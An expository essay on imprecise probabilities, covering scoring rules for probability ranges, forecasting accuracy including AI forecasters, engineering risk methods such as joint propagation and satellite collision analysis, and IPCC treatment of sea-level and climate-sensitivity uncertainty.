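Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this idea to ranges. It adds up a forecaster's lower probabilities and her upper probabilities, then checks that the number of events that happen lies between the two sums. Someone who gives each of 20 events a range of 5% to 30% passes if between one and six of them happen. A forecaster who gives every event a range of 0% to 100% always passes, although those forecasts contain no information.

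The obvious fix is to penalize width. For example, a range could receive the Brier penalty of whichever end is nearer the outcome, plus c times its width. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair should report 50%. But if c is 0.25, her penalty is 0.25 for reporting 50% and only 0.19 for reporting 25% to 75%, however the coin lands. If c is 0.1, her best report is 10% to 90%. She does best to report 50% only when c is at least 0.5, and by then a range never lowers the expected penalty. The width she reports therefore depends on the choice of c and is no guide to her evidence.

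Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous score that gives each forecast a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a related proof for questions with two outcomes that is easy to follow with numbers.

Suppose a rule scores single probabilities with the Brier score and gives the range 5% to 30% a penalty of 0.64 if a catastrophe happens. A forecast of 20% gets the same penalty in that case. (Some single probability will always match the range's penalty, because Brier penalties run continuously from 0 to 1.) If there is no catastrophe, the 20% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04.

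If the range gets more than 0.04 in that case, the 20% forecast is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody should report the range. If the range gets less than 0.04, nobody should report 20%, even someone who knows the chance is exactly 20%. The range must therefore get 0.04 too, which means it always gets the same score as the 20% forecast.

Some philosophers hold that every rule of rational belief must derive from the pursuit of accuracy. Schoenfield concludes that they cannot also require a range of probabilities for a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5% and 95%, because some single probability is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the range.

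Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016), show that six assumptions about accuracy and ranges cannot all be true, and that the result also covers belief functions on finite frames. They would give up the assumption that a rational person must regard her own belief as the only rational one. Under some further plausible conditions, every remaining measure gives a range the same score as a single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0 to 1" and "50%" always get the same score.

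They do not think this counts against ranges, which are meant to reflect the quality of the evidence. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton-chop whiskers, while someone else believes it only because he thinks every 19th-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but only the historian's rests on good evidence. This reply seems right, but it means a good score cannot show that a panel was right to report a range.

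James Joyce has suggested giving a range of probabilities a set of scores, one for each probability in it. If a catastrophe happened, the range 5% to 30% would then have Brier penalties from 0.49 to 0.90. A forecast of 20% would have a penalty of 0.64, which lies between those two, so it would be neither better nor worse than the range.

Analysts who need a score may convert a probability range to a single probability. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) did this with ranges that experts had given for a diagnostic program, to compute Brier scores. It adds that estimates for a disease can score badly just because its symptoms are not clear-cut, since even a good expert will then give many probabilities near 50%.

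### Tying the score to a decision

Recent attempts to get around the impossibility results take into account the person who will use the forecast. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a range by the loss a user suffers after acting on it, assuming the user follows maximin. They find that the range with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for single probabilities the two goals coincide.

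Scoring by one decision also reveals little about the range. The safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, so a minister who follows maximin buys it whenever the upper probability is above 1%. Ranges of 0 to 2% and 0 to 100% therefore both receive a penalty of 1.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the decision-maker tell the forecaster how she will turn a reported range into a decision, and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting gain. Reporting the true range is then one of the forecaster's best options, but other reports may do equally well. For example, if the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 10% to 50% loses nothing by reporting exactly 30%.

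They propose that the minister choose the rule at random after receiving the report, from a distribution she has announced in advance. She might draw a weight between 0 and 1 and use it to average the two ends of the reported range. If the minister's loss is the Brier penalty, every weight is equally likely, and the forecaster judges her prospects by the same weight, then reporting 30% instead of 10% to 50% raises the forecaster's penalty by about 0.013 on average. This gives her a reason to report both ends honestly.

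This approach is ingenious but poorly suited to public decisions. It requires a decision in which every probability has its own best action, whereas many policy choices are closer to yes or no. It also conflicts with fixing a Hurwicz weight in advance, since Singh and colleagues show that a fixed rule of that kind cannot guarantee honest ranges. Few voters would want a government to decide by lot how cautious to be about a catastrophe.

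Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary proper score and examine which forecasts a person would find acceptable under it. If she follows E-admissibility, these are exactly the probabilities in her credal set, because each probability is the best forecast for someone who holds it. Under maximality, forecasts in any gaps between those probabilities are also acceptable. Under maximin, only one forecast is acceptable. With the Brier score, it is 50% if her range includes 50%, because that forecast guarantees a penalty of 0.25, and otherwise it is the end of her range nearest to 50%.

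A maximin forecaster whose range is 1.6% to 12.7% would therefore report 12.7%, and one whose range is 0 to 76% would report 50%. Under another strictly proper score, the second would report 58%. A panel that asks cautious experts for single numbers may get figures that depend on the scoring rule as well as the evidence.

### How people give and read ranges

Even a perfect scoring rule would not help if people had no stable bounds to report. Single-number estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the answer format, and there is little reason to expect bounds to be more stable.

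Ranges for quantities are easier to check than ranges for probabilities, because the true value eventually becomes known. In an experiment in the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges they were 98% sure contained various quantities. About 40% of the true values fell outside, instead of the expected 2%. Feedback reduced the errors, but the ranges remained much too narrow.

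Forecasts of AI progress show a similar problem on a small scale. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts from an expert panel. He found that three outcomes fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, both because he had expected much slower progress. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Five forecasts are too few to judge calibration. If these were 80% intervals and the errors were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about a quarter of the time.

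A person's range may still be useful alongside a best estimate. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, treats the two as different aspects of one vague belief and presents some evidence that combining them can help make a group's pooled estimate more accurate.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials sometimes fear. Trust fell only slightly when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of numbers. The experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, so people might react differently to a very wide range for a catastrophe. Readers can also misunderstand ranges, as they often do with those from the UN climate panel.

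The psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred two experts who agreed on a vague estimate to two who gave conflicting precise ones, and thought the conflicting experts less trustworthy. A panel split between 0.12% and 20% could therefore seem more credible by publishing one joint range, but this would hide that hardly any of its members gave estimates in between.

### What near-term forecasts can test

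Forecasts about the next few years can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives results for individual questions in the institute's 2022 tournament. Of the 38 questions that had resolved, four concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. On those four, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%.

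The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, so their Brier penalties for that outcome would be 0.95 and 0.84, close to the maximum of 1. But the four questions are not independent, since anyone who misjudged the general speed of AI progress would probably have got all of them wrong.

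Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so the accuracy scores are not grounds for preferring high or low estimates of extinction risk.

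AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

This success may not extend to forecasts about AI itself. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

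These misses are a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress, but they are much weaker evidence about what powerful systems will do. The superforecasters' estimate for Carlsmith's argument was low because of its later premises, about whether AI systems would seek power and succeed in taking it from humanity, and scores on mathematics tests do not measure either of these.

Policy also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments restrict AI development. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ over many runs. This could let them score forecasts even of disasters that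 are rare in the game, but accurate forecasts there would be only indirect evidence that a forecaster can predict a real catastrophe.

The real event can supply at most one outcome, and nobody would be left to record it if humans went extinct. The median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's was 20%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that result will have been only 1.25 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Pooling many rare risks would give more data, but even a modest test of accuracy would need far more questions than any tournament includes.

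A single event also can't show whether a range is well calibrated. The number of catastrophes will be either 0 or 1, so a range of 5% to 30% fails the calibration test for ranges either way. The range of 0 to 76% from Walley's model passes if no catastrophe happens, and a range of 0 to 100% always passes.

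## Use in engineering: contamination, spacecraft and systems that have not failed

Engineers also have to judge failures too rare for their frequency to be measured. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems less than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this by testing. Engineers cannot stage a severe nuclear accident to test a new reactor, or drill enough holes to map all the soil beneath a polluted site. In such cases they usually have good data on a few quantities and experts' ranges for the rest.

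Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, advise analysts to represent each quantity according to what they know about it. Many precise measurements of something that varies, such as rainfall, justify a probability distribution. If an expert can give only outer limits, the analyst should use an interval. If the expert also thinks some values within those limits are more plausible than others, the analyst should use a possibility distribution. A p-box suits a quantity whose type of distribution is known but whose average is not. The analyst then needs a way to use these different representations together in one model.

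### Joint propagation step by step

Dubois and Guyonnet describe a method called joint propagation, which combines random sampling with interval arithmetic:

1. Draw a random value for each variable input from its probability distribution.
2. Pick a level between 0 and 1. For each input with a possibility distribution, take the interval of values whose grade is at least that level, which is called a cut.
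3. Find the lowest and highest outputs that the model can give with those random values and intervals.
4. Repeat for other levels and other random draws, and give each output interval its share of the mass.
5. Add up the mass of the intervals that lie entirely above the safety limit to get the belief (Bel) that the output exceeds it. Add the mass of the intervals that lie partly above it to get the plausibility (Pl).

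Suppose the concentration of a pollutant in a dry year has a possibility grade of 1 between 2 and 3, and 0.5 in the rest of the range from 1 to 5. The concentration doubles in wet years, which are half of all years according to records. The limit is 3.5. Levels above 0.5 give the interval from 2 to 3, and all other levels give the interval from 1 to 5. Combining these two intervals with dry and wet years gives four cases, each with a mass of 0.25.

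| Year | Level of the cut | Concentration | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Above 0.5 | 2 to 3 | No |
| Dry | 0.5 or below | 1 to 5 | Possibly |
| Wet | Above 0.5 | 4 to 6 | Yes |
| Wet | 0.5 or below | 2 to 10 | Possibly |

The belief that the concentration exceeds the limit is 0.25, and the plausibility is 0.75. Half of the mass is uncommitted because the experts' ranges are wide, and more years of rainfall records would not reduce that share.

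### Solvent in the groundwater

Baudrit (2005), in *Représentation et propagation de connaissances imprécises et incertaines*, applied this method to a simplified real case. About 670 litres of the solvent trichloroethylene had spilled onto 21 square metres of ground. Baudrit assessed whether the solvent's concentration in the groundwater 300 metres away would exceed the World Health Organization's limit of 10 micrograms per litre. If not, the polluted soil could stay in place, with monitoring.

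Only rainfall, with 30 years of records from a weather station in Toulouse, had enough data for a probability distribution. Baudrit had a single published half-life for the solvent's breakdown, and took a fifth of the corresponding rate as a cautious lower limit. Three published formulas for how far the pollution spreads along its path gave 7, 30 and 72 metres. He represented this quantity with a possibility distribution from 5 to 150 metres that peaked at 50.

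He first gave every input a single probability distribution, as most analysts would, treated the inputs as independent, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all of them. The concentration exceeded the limit in 12% of the runs. Joint propagation gave an upper probability of 100% and a lower probability close to 0 for exceeding the limit.

Baudrit comments that officials might accept a risk of 12% but could not accept one that might be 100%. Refusing a risk that might be 100% is a cautious value judgement, like maximin, and not a result of the calculation. The range of almost 0 to 100% shows that the 12% came mostly from the analyst's choice of distribution shapes and from the assumption of independence, which an official who saw only the 12% would not know. The range is not evidence that the water will be polluted.

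Assuming independence makes extreme combinations look very unlikely. Suppose all that is known about ten constants is that each lies between 0 and 1. If an analyst gives each a uniform distribution and treats them as independent, the probability that their sum exceeds 9 is about one in 3.6 million. The evidence does not support such confidence, since the constants might all be high, for instance because one laboratory measured them all with a faulty instrument.

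The bounds are sometimes narrower. In an illustrative example by Dubois and Guyonnet, a chlorinated solvent contaminates drinking water. The level of pollution and the length of people's exposure have probability distributions, while three other inputs, including how much water people drink and how strongly the solvent causes cancer, have possibility distributions. The authorities tolerate an added cancer risk of one in 100,000 per person. The probability of exceeding that threshold is 5% in a Monte Carlo simulation and between 0 and 38% under joint propagation.

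Since such an interval "may baffle a decision-maker", they also propose a single figure, the confidence index. With two-thirds of the weight on the pessimistic bound and one-third on the optimistic one, the index gives 80% confidence that the risk is below the threshold. This resembles the Hurwicz rule, and the weights are just as subjective. *Joint propagation of variability and imprecision*, an article on groundwater contamination, defends a similar average on the grounds that the subjective choice then comes at the end, where people can see it, rather than in the choice of input distributions. That is an advantage, but the figure also depends on what the analyst averages. The index averages the risk levels on the two bounding curves, whereas averaging the two probabilities with the same weights would have given about 75%.

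### Which dependence to assume

Joint propagation still requires assumptions about dependence. The version described above uses the same level for every cut, which treats the experts as all cautious or all overconfident. A variant picks a separate level for each input, which treats the sources as independent. In the groundwater case, the upper probability was 100% under both versions.

Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, tested these two versions and two others on a lead-polluted former ironworks in the south of France. Consultants had set a clean-up target of 300 milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil. Since no clean-up could achieve exactly that level across the whole site, Baudrit and Dubois allowed for levels from 40 to 500, with 300 as the most plausible. A calculation using only probability distributions gave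 a 30% chance that a child living there would swallow more lead than the World Health Organization allows. The other methods showed that the probability could be much higher, and Baudrit and Dubois recommended a stricter target.

One of the four methods, which uses p-boxes and makes no assumptions about dependence, gave wider bounds than the evidence required. Because it combines quantities two at a time, it allows for an impossible case in which each of three quantities falls whenever either of the others rises. If B falls when A rises, and C falls when B rises, then C must rise with A. In a small numerical example, this method gave an upper probability of 100%, while the correct bound was 75%. Baudrit and Dubois found the correct bound by searching directly for the joint mass function with the highest plausibility, but that requires a separate optimisation for every bound.

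### The Sandia challenge problems

Researchers who favoured different formalisms had rarely worked on the same problems, so Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave them a shared set. Participants discussed their answers at a workshop in 2002 and published them in a journal issue in 2004. One problem concerned a weight on a spring. Another used only the formula (a + b)ᵃ, with various kinds of information about a and b, such as a single interval, several experts' intervals, or a distribution with uncertain parameters.

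In the simplest version, a is between 0.1 and 1 and b is between 0 and 1, so the output must be between 0.69 and 2. Making the same mistake as in the p(doom) formula, by choosing the value of a separately each time it appears, would reduce the lower limit to 0.1.

The formalisms differ more on how likely the output is to exceed 1.5. If a and b are independent and each is equally likely to take any value in its interval, the probability is about 8%. If the analyst uses only the intervals, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The answers differ because the 8% relies on two assumptions that are not given in the problem.

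Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues (2004) reported in *Summary from the Epistemic Uncertainty Workshop* that participants disagreed a good deal about methods and fundamental questions but largely agreed about the answers. Some maintained that probability theory could handle every kind of uncertainty in the problems, though most thought that ignorance raised issues of its own. The topics they considered unfinished included how to question experts, merge their answers and treat dependence. This is a modest result for possibility theory and belief functions, because the difficult choices come before the calculation, whichever formalism is used.

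### When poor tracking makes a collision look unlikely

Satellite operators have a stronger reason to distrust single probabilities. When two satellites are about to pass each other, operators estimate the distance between them from tracking data and compute the probability of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how worse data can make the satellites look safer in this calculation.

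Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres, and the data suggest that they will miss each other by 50 metres. The standard formula gives these probabilities for different tracking errors:

| Standard deviation of the error | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 16 metres | 0.2% |
| 35 metres | 1.5% |
| 200 metres | 0.12% |
| 1,600 metres | 0.002% |

At first, a larger error raises the calculated probability of a collision. But the satellites collide only if their true separation falls within a small circle. As the error grows further, the formula spreads the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls within the circle.

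For a combined radius R and a standard deviation S, the probability can never exceed

1 − exp(−R²/2S²),

which is its value when the data point to a direct hit. If S is ten times R, that maximum is 0.5%. The operator will therefore be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Errors of this size are normal, because satellites measure metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

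Balch and colleagues point out that the calculation would make sense if the orbit itself were random. If two satellites are on a collision course and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. But recomputing the same orbit from worse data doesn't change either satellite's path, so it is a mistake to treat epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatory.

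Operators know that the calculated probabilities are low and compensate by using low thresholds. One NASA team, for example, treats any probability above 0.044% as high risk. This threshold catches about 91% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, but only 65% when S is 20 times R. Once S is more than about 34 times R, it catches none, because the probability stays below the threshold whatever the data. The protection from a single threshold therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tracking.

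### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond satellites. It arises whenever an analyst uses data to estimate an unknown quantity and expresses the result as an ordinary continuous probability distribution. For any degree of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is some false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least that degree of belief at least that often.

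The proof uses a very small interval around the true value. A continuous distribution puts very little probability on that interval, so it puts nearly all of its probability on the false statement that the quantity lies outside it. For example, if a room's temperature is exactly 20°C, almost any thermometer reading will lead to near-certainty that the temperature is not between 19.999°C and 20.001°C.

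That statement has no practical importance, so false confidence in it does no harm. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the theorem affects anything important. The theorem matters for satellites because the small region is the one in which they collide.

"Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem" proposes that methods should meet a standard developed by Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. If a statement is false, the chance that the method assigns it a belief of 99% or more should be at most 1%, and similarly for every other level. No ordinary continuous probability distribution meets this standard, but a confidence region does if the analyst treats it as a possibility distribution. A 99% confidence region assigns a possibility of 1 to every value inside it and 0.01 to every value outside.

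For satellites, this leads to a simple rule. The operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position, wide enough to contain the true position 99.9% of the time, and acts if the two regions overlap. Under the usual assumptions about tracking errors, the operator then misses at most 0.23% of real collision courses, however poor the data. However, the rule raises more alarms. If the tracking error for each satellite has a standard deviation of 200 metres in every direction, the rule flags every pass with an estimated distance of less than 1.6 kilometres. Several days before a pass, operators can often respond by taking more measurements to shrink the regions, rather than by moving the satellite.

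A Bayesian can reply that the low probabilities are correct. Suppose the positions at which one satellite passes another are spread evenly over a region much larger than the tracking error. When S is ten times R, most passes that look like direct hits are misses by 50 or 100 metres, and only about 0.5% are collisions, which matches the formula. Balch and colleagues ask how many real collisions the method catches, whereas the Bayesian asks how many passes with similar data end in a collision. A probability of 0.5% may also be well above the break-even point for moving a satellite. If the tracking is so poor that no result could justify a manoeuvre, better tracking may be worth paying for, like the test of the new valve.

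This reply seems right for satellites, but it relies on many passes to support the prior. Without such a record, the even spread is one more assumption. However, the standard that Balch and colleagues propose is easy to meet by committing to nothing, since a vacuous belief function never gives a false statement any belief. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't settle the wider debate, and that methods with good error rates can still give plainly counterintuitive results.

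### A system that has never failed

Many safety systems, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, have never failed when needed. Assessors have some evidence about how carefully the designers worked and how the system performed in tests, but seldom enough to justify a full prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem with an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one or two statements she can defend, then uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them.

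Suppose she is 90% confident that a system fails on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed. The worst prior that fits this puts a weight of 0.9 on a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 0.1 on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next occasion is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.009%.

Almost all of this comes from her 10% doubt. If the system then works 1,000 times in a row, it cannot be one that always fails, so a different prior becomes the worst. If q is the failure rate that receives the weight of 0.1, the probability of failure next time is

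[0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.0001 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × q] / [0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

This is highest when q is about 0.11%. A much higher failure rate would probably have shown up in 1,000 trials, and a much lower one would do less harm. The upper bound is then 0.014%, or about one in 7,200.

The method is called Bayesian, but it uses a credal set. It updates every prior that fits the assessor's statement and takes the highest result. It also avoids the belief inertia that affects vacuous credal sets. After the same 1,000 trials, Walley's model for events that have never happened gives an upper bound of 2/1,002, or 0.2%, with s = 2. The assessor's confidence in the design therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 14.

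The weakness of this bound is that it depends on her initial confidence. If she is only 50% confident at the start, the bound after 1,000 successes is 0.038%, nearly three times as high. The bound can't fall below one in 10,000 however many successes follow, because her initial statement is consistent with that rate. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will depend on the system, so a thousand successes in mild conditions are weak evidence of how it would perform in a severe accident.

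### Confidence in a safety case

Regulators in several industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, when no single test can show this. A main claim, such as "the reactor will shut down when it must", rests on narrower claims about particular hazards, and each of these rests on tests, calculations or reviews. The reader must then decide how confident to be in the whole argument.

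Belief functions seem well suited to assessing systems that have not failed, because they distinguish weak support for a claim from evidence against it. If testing supports a claim with a mass of 0.8 and a review supports it with 0.7, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.94. The rule assumes that the two sources are independent, so this figure would be too high if the testers and reviewers relied on the same mistaken specification.

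*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined twelve proposals, several using Dempster-Shafer theory, for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Their proponents had mostly supported them with examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and obtained implausible answers from every proposal. They concluded that nobody should rely on such calculations to approve a critical system until there is better evidence that the methods work.

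If a safety case lists ten hazards, and the belief that engineers have dealt with each one is 0.95, averaging these figures gives 0.95 for the whole case. If there turns out to be no evidence at all about one hazard, the average falls only to 0.855, although that hazard alone could destroy the system. Multiplying the figures would instead give 0. But multiplication gives the original case only 0.60, and if the engineers divide the same hazards into 20, each still with a belief of 0.95, it gives 0.36, so the more thorough analysis looks worse. Neither method accounts for a hazard that nobody has listed.

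Belief functions may still help reviewers find the claims with the least support. The counterexamples are mainly a reason not to set a pass mark for the final number.

### Aven's position and the extent of use

The risk scientist Terje Aven has long argued that a probability is an incomplete description of a risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that risk consists of the possible consequences of an activity, their severity and the uncertainty about them. A probability describes that uncertainty from one assessor's point of view. Aven discusses intervals, possibility theory and belief functions as alternatives, and recommends that assessors also rate the knowledge behind their figures as strong, moderate or weak. An assessor might say that the probability of an error is between 25% (the chance of two heads in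 two coin tosses) and 50% (the chance of heads in one toss), and that the knowledge behind this estimate is weak.

Such ratings are easy to understand and give a minister information that a bare number does not, but it is less clear what she should do with them. A probability of 5% based on weak knowledge could be too high or too low, and she cannot tell from the rating by how much. With a range, she can at least see which actions remain reasonable throughout it. The range needs a rating too, because its width is a poor guide to the evidence behind it.

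Aven also has doubts about intervals. Dubois and Guyonnet report his objection that bounds containing only what the data support may leave out the scientific judgement that a risk assessment is supposed to provide. They reply that bounds are also judgements, since two experts can give different bounds without contradicting each other. This is a good answer to the charge that intervals contain no judgement, but a minister given a range of 0 to 38% still has to supply the rest of the judgement herself or ask for something like the confidence index.

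These methods have found many applications over several decades but remain a minority choice. Dubois and Guyonnet list studies of accident sequences at a nuclear power plant in Taiwan, air pollution and leaks from underground carbon dioxide stores. *Uncertainty propagation in a model* uses joint propagation to estimate how much dioxin from a waste gasification plant reaches the ground, because there was too little information to choose probability distributions without arbitrary assumptions.

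For *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 publications, then screened them for relevance. They found that probabilistic methods still predominate, and that in many fields alternatives such as belief functions and fuzzy methods are little used in everyday risk management. They left imprecise probability and p-boxes out of their main classification because these only partly fit their focus on methods in common operational use. That omission suggests that credal sets are even less common in practice than belief functions, although a review of publications can't measure what engineers do at work.

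Habit and the extra work are probably both part of the explanation. An ordinary simulation runs the model once for each set of random values, while joint propagation has to find the model's lowest and highest outputs for every combination of intervals. Baudrit could not tell in advance which input values would produce the extremes of his groundwater model, so he needed a separate search procedure to find them.

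## Climate assessment: sea level, tipping points and the limits of likelihood

Climate scientists have used many of the same methods as engineers, but their results go to governments and planners worldwide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, began to standardise its language for uncertainty in its 2001 report. Coastal planners have since had to turn that language into building codes and sea wall heights, and they have not always understood it as the IPCC intended.

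### Likelihood and confidence

Since 2013, IPCC authors have formally distinguished likelihood from confidence. Likelihood expresses probability, with "likely" meaning 66% to 100% and "very likely" meaning 90% to 100%. Confidence describes the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the likelihood terms are usually imprecise probabilities, since each covers a range.

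In 2013, for example, the IPCC judged with medium confidence that sea level was likely to rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions were high. Taken literally, this allows every probability distribution that gives the interval at least 66%. The remaining 34% or less could be divided in any way between smaller and larger rises. The probability of a rise above 0.98 metres, which someone designing a sea wall most needs to know, could therefore be anything from 0 to 34%.

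The confidence scale serves much the same purpose as Aven's ratings of the knowledge behind a probability. Kopp and colleagues link low confidence to what Ellsberg called ambiguity, where several probability distributions are reasonable and experts cannot agree on how to weight them.

The difference between an improbable event and an ambiguous one matters most for ice sheets. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the shelves, and that nobody knew "whether the models err on the optimistic or pessimistic side". The IPCC nevertheless described a rapid collapse within a century as "unlikely" in 1990, of "low" likelihood in 1995 and "very unlikely" in 2001. It left collapse out of its tables of projections.

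After scientists made observations of the ice that existing models could not explain, the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) gave no likelihood for future changes in ice flow. It published the spread of the model results, warned that they left out rapid changes in ice flow, and listed a possible extra rise of up to 17 centimetres without adding it to the totals. Some observers thought this was courageous, while others thought that including only some ice processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned with the incomplete totals alone. If so, leaving the risk unquantified had the same effect on their plans as setting it to zero.

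### Belief functions for climate sensitivity

Researchers who applied belief functions to climate change started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. For decades the usual estimate was 1.5 to 4.5°C. By the early 2000s several groups had derived probability distributions for it from past temperatures, but the distributions disagreed.

*Climate Projections for the 21st Century Using Random Sets* (Kriegler and Held, 2003) drew a p-box around some of them and converted it into masses on intervals. It did the same for the cooling effect of aerosols, used plain intervals for six other quantities, and combined all eight in a simple climate model, much as engineers do in joint propagation.

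The results were nearly vacuous. The IPCC's range for warming between 1860 and 2100 was 1.8 to 6.6°C. Kriegler and Held found that the probability of warming within that range could be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the probability of more than 6.6°C could be as high as 96.5%.

Some of this width came from future emissions, which they left almost completely open, and some came from treating aerosol cooling and climate sensitivity as independent. The warming so far fits a very sensitive climate in which aerosols have offset some of the warming, and it also fits a less sensitive climate with little aerosol cooling. Assuming independence adds combinations that fit the record badly, such as a very sensitive climate with little aerosol cooling, which should have produced more warming than has been observed.

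Later work produced tighter bounds for climate sensitivity. The table includes figures from *Utilizing belief functions for the estimation of future climate change* (Kriegler and Held, 2005) and *Imprecise Probability Analysis for Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Kriegler, 2005). Kriegler updated the bounds in the second work with the 20th-century temperature record.

| Probability that climate sensitivity is | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
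|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegler and Held, 2003 | 0 to 25% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 75% |
| Kriegler and Held, 2005 | 0 to 8% | 12 to 100% | 0 to 80% |
| Kriegler, before updating | 0 to 7% | 31 to 98% | 2 to 62% |
| Kriegler, after updating | below 0.1% | 53 to 99% | 1 to 47% |

The apparent success of belief functions in the last row depends on the choice of updating rule. Kriegler used Dempster's rule. When he instead applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set, he obtained no meaningful bounds, which he attributes mainly to having started from a belief function. Dempster's ranges always lie inside those from Bayes' rule, so some of the apparent learning may have come from the rule rather than the temperature record. In Kriegler's direct statistical tests, that record ruled out only climate sensitivities below 1.1°C.

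Even so, his bounds implied that warming was very unlikely to stay below 2°C in the 21st century without new policies. Only a strict limit on greenhouse gases, equivalent to about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, raised the lower probability of staying below 2°C above a negligible level.

### Sixteen experts and one dissenter

Researchers have also used climate sensitivity to test ways of combining expert judgments. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and obtained a probability distribution from each. Fifteen gave broadly overlapping answers, but one was certain that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C.

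Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model*, converted each of the 16 distributions into a possibility distribution by the betting method of Dubois, Prade and Smets. He then compared several rules for merging them. One rule, for schools of thought, resembles Dubois and Prade's compromise for groups of sources. It counts evidence only once when members of a school share it, and it keeps every outcome that any school supports.

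| Rule | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 to 69% | 27 to 93% | 0 to 45% |
| Dempster, each expert 80% reliable | 2 to 3% | 97 to 98% | 0% |
| Keep whatever any expert supports | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Four schools of thought | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 61% |

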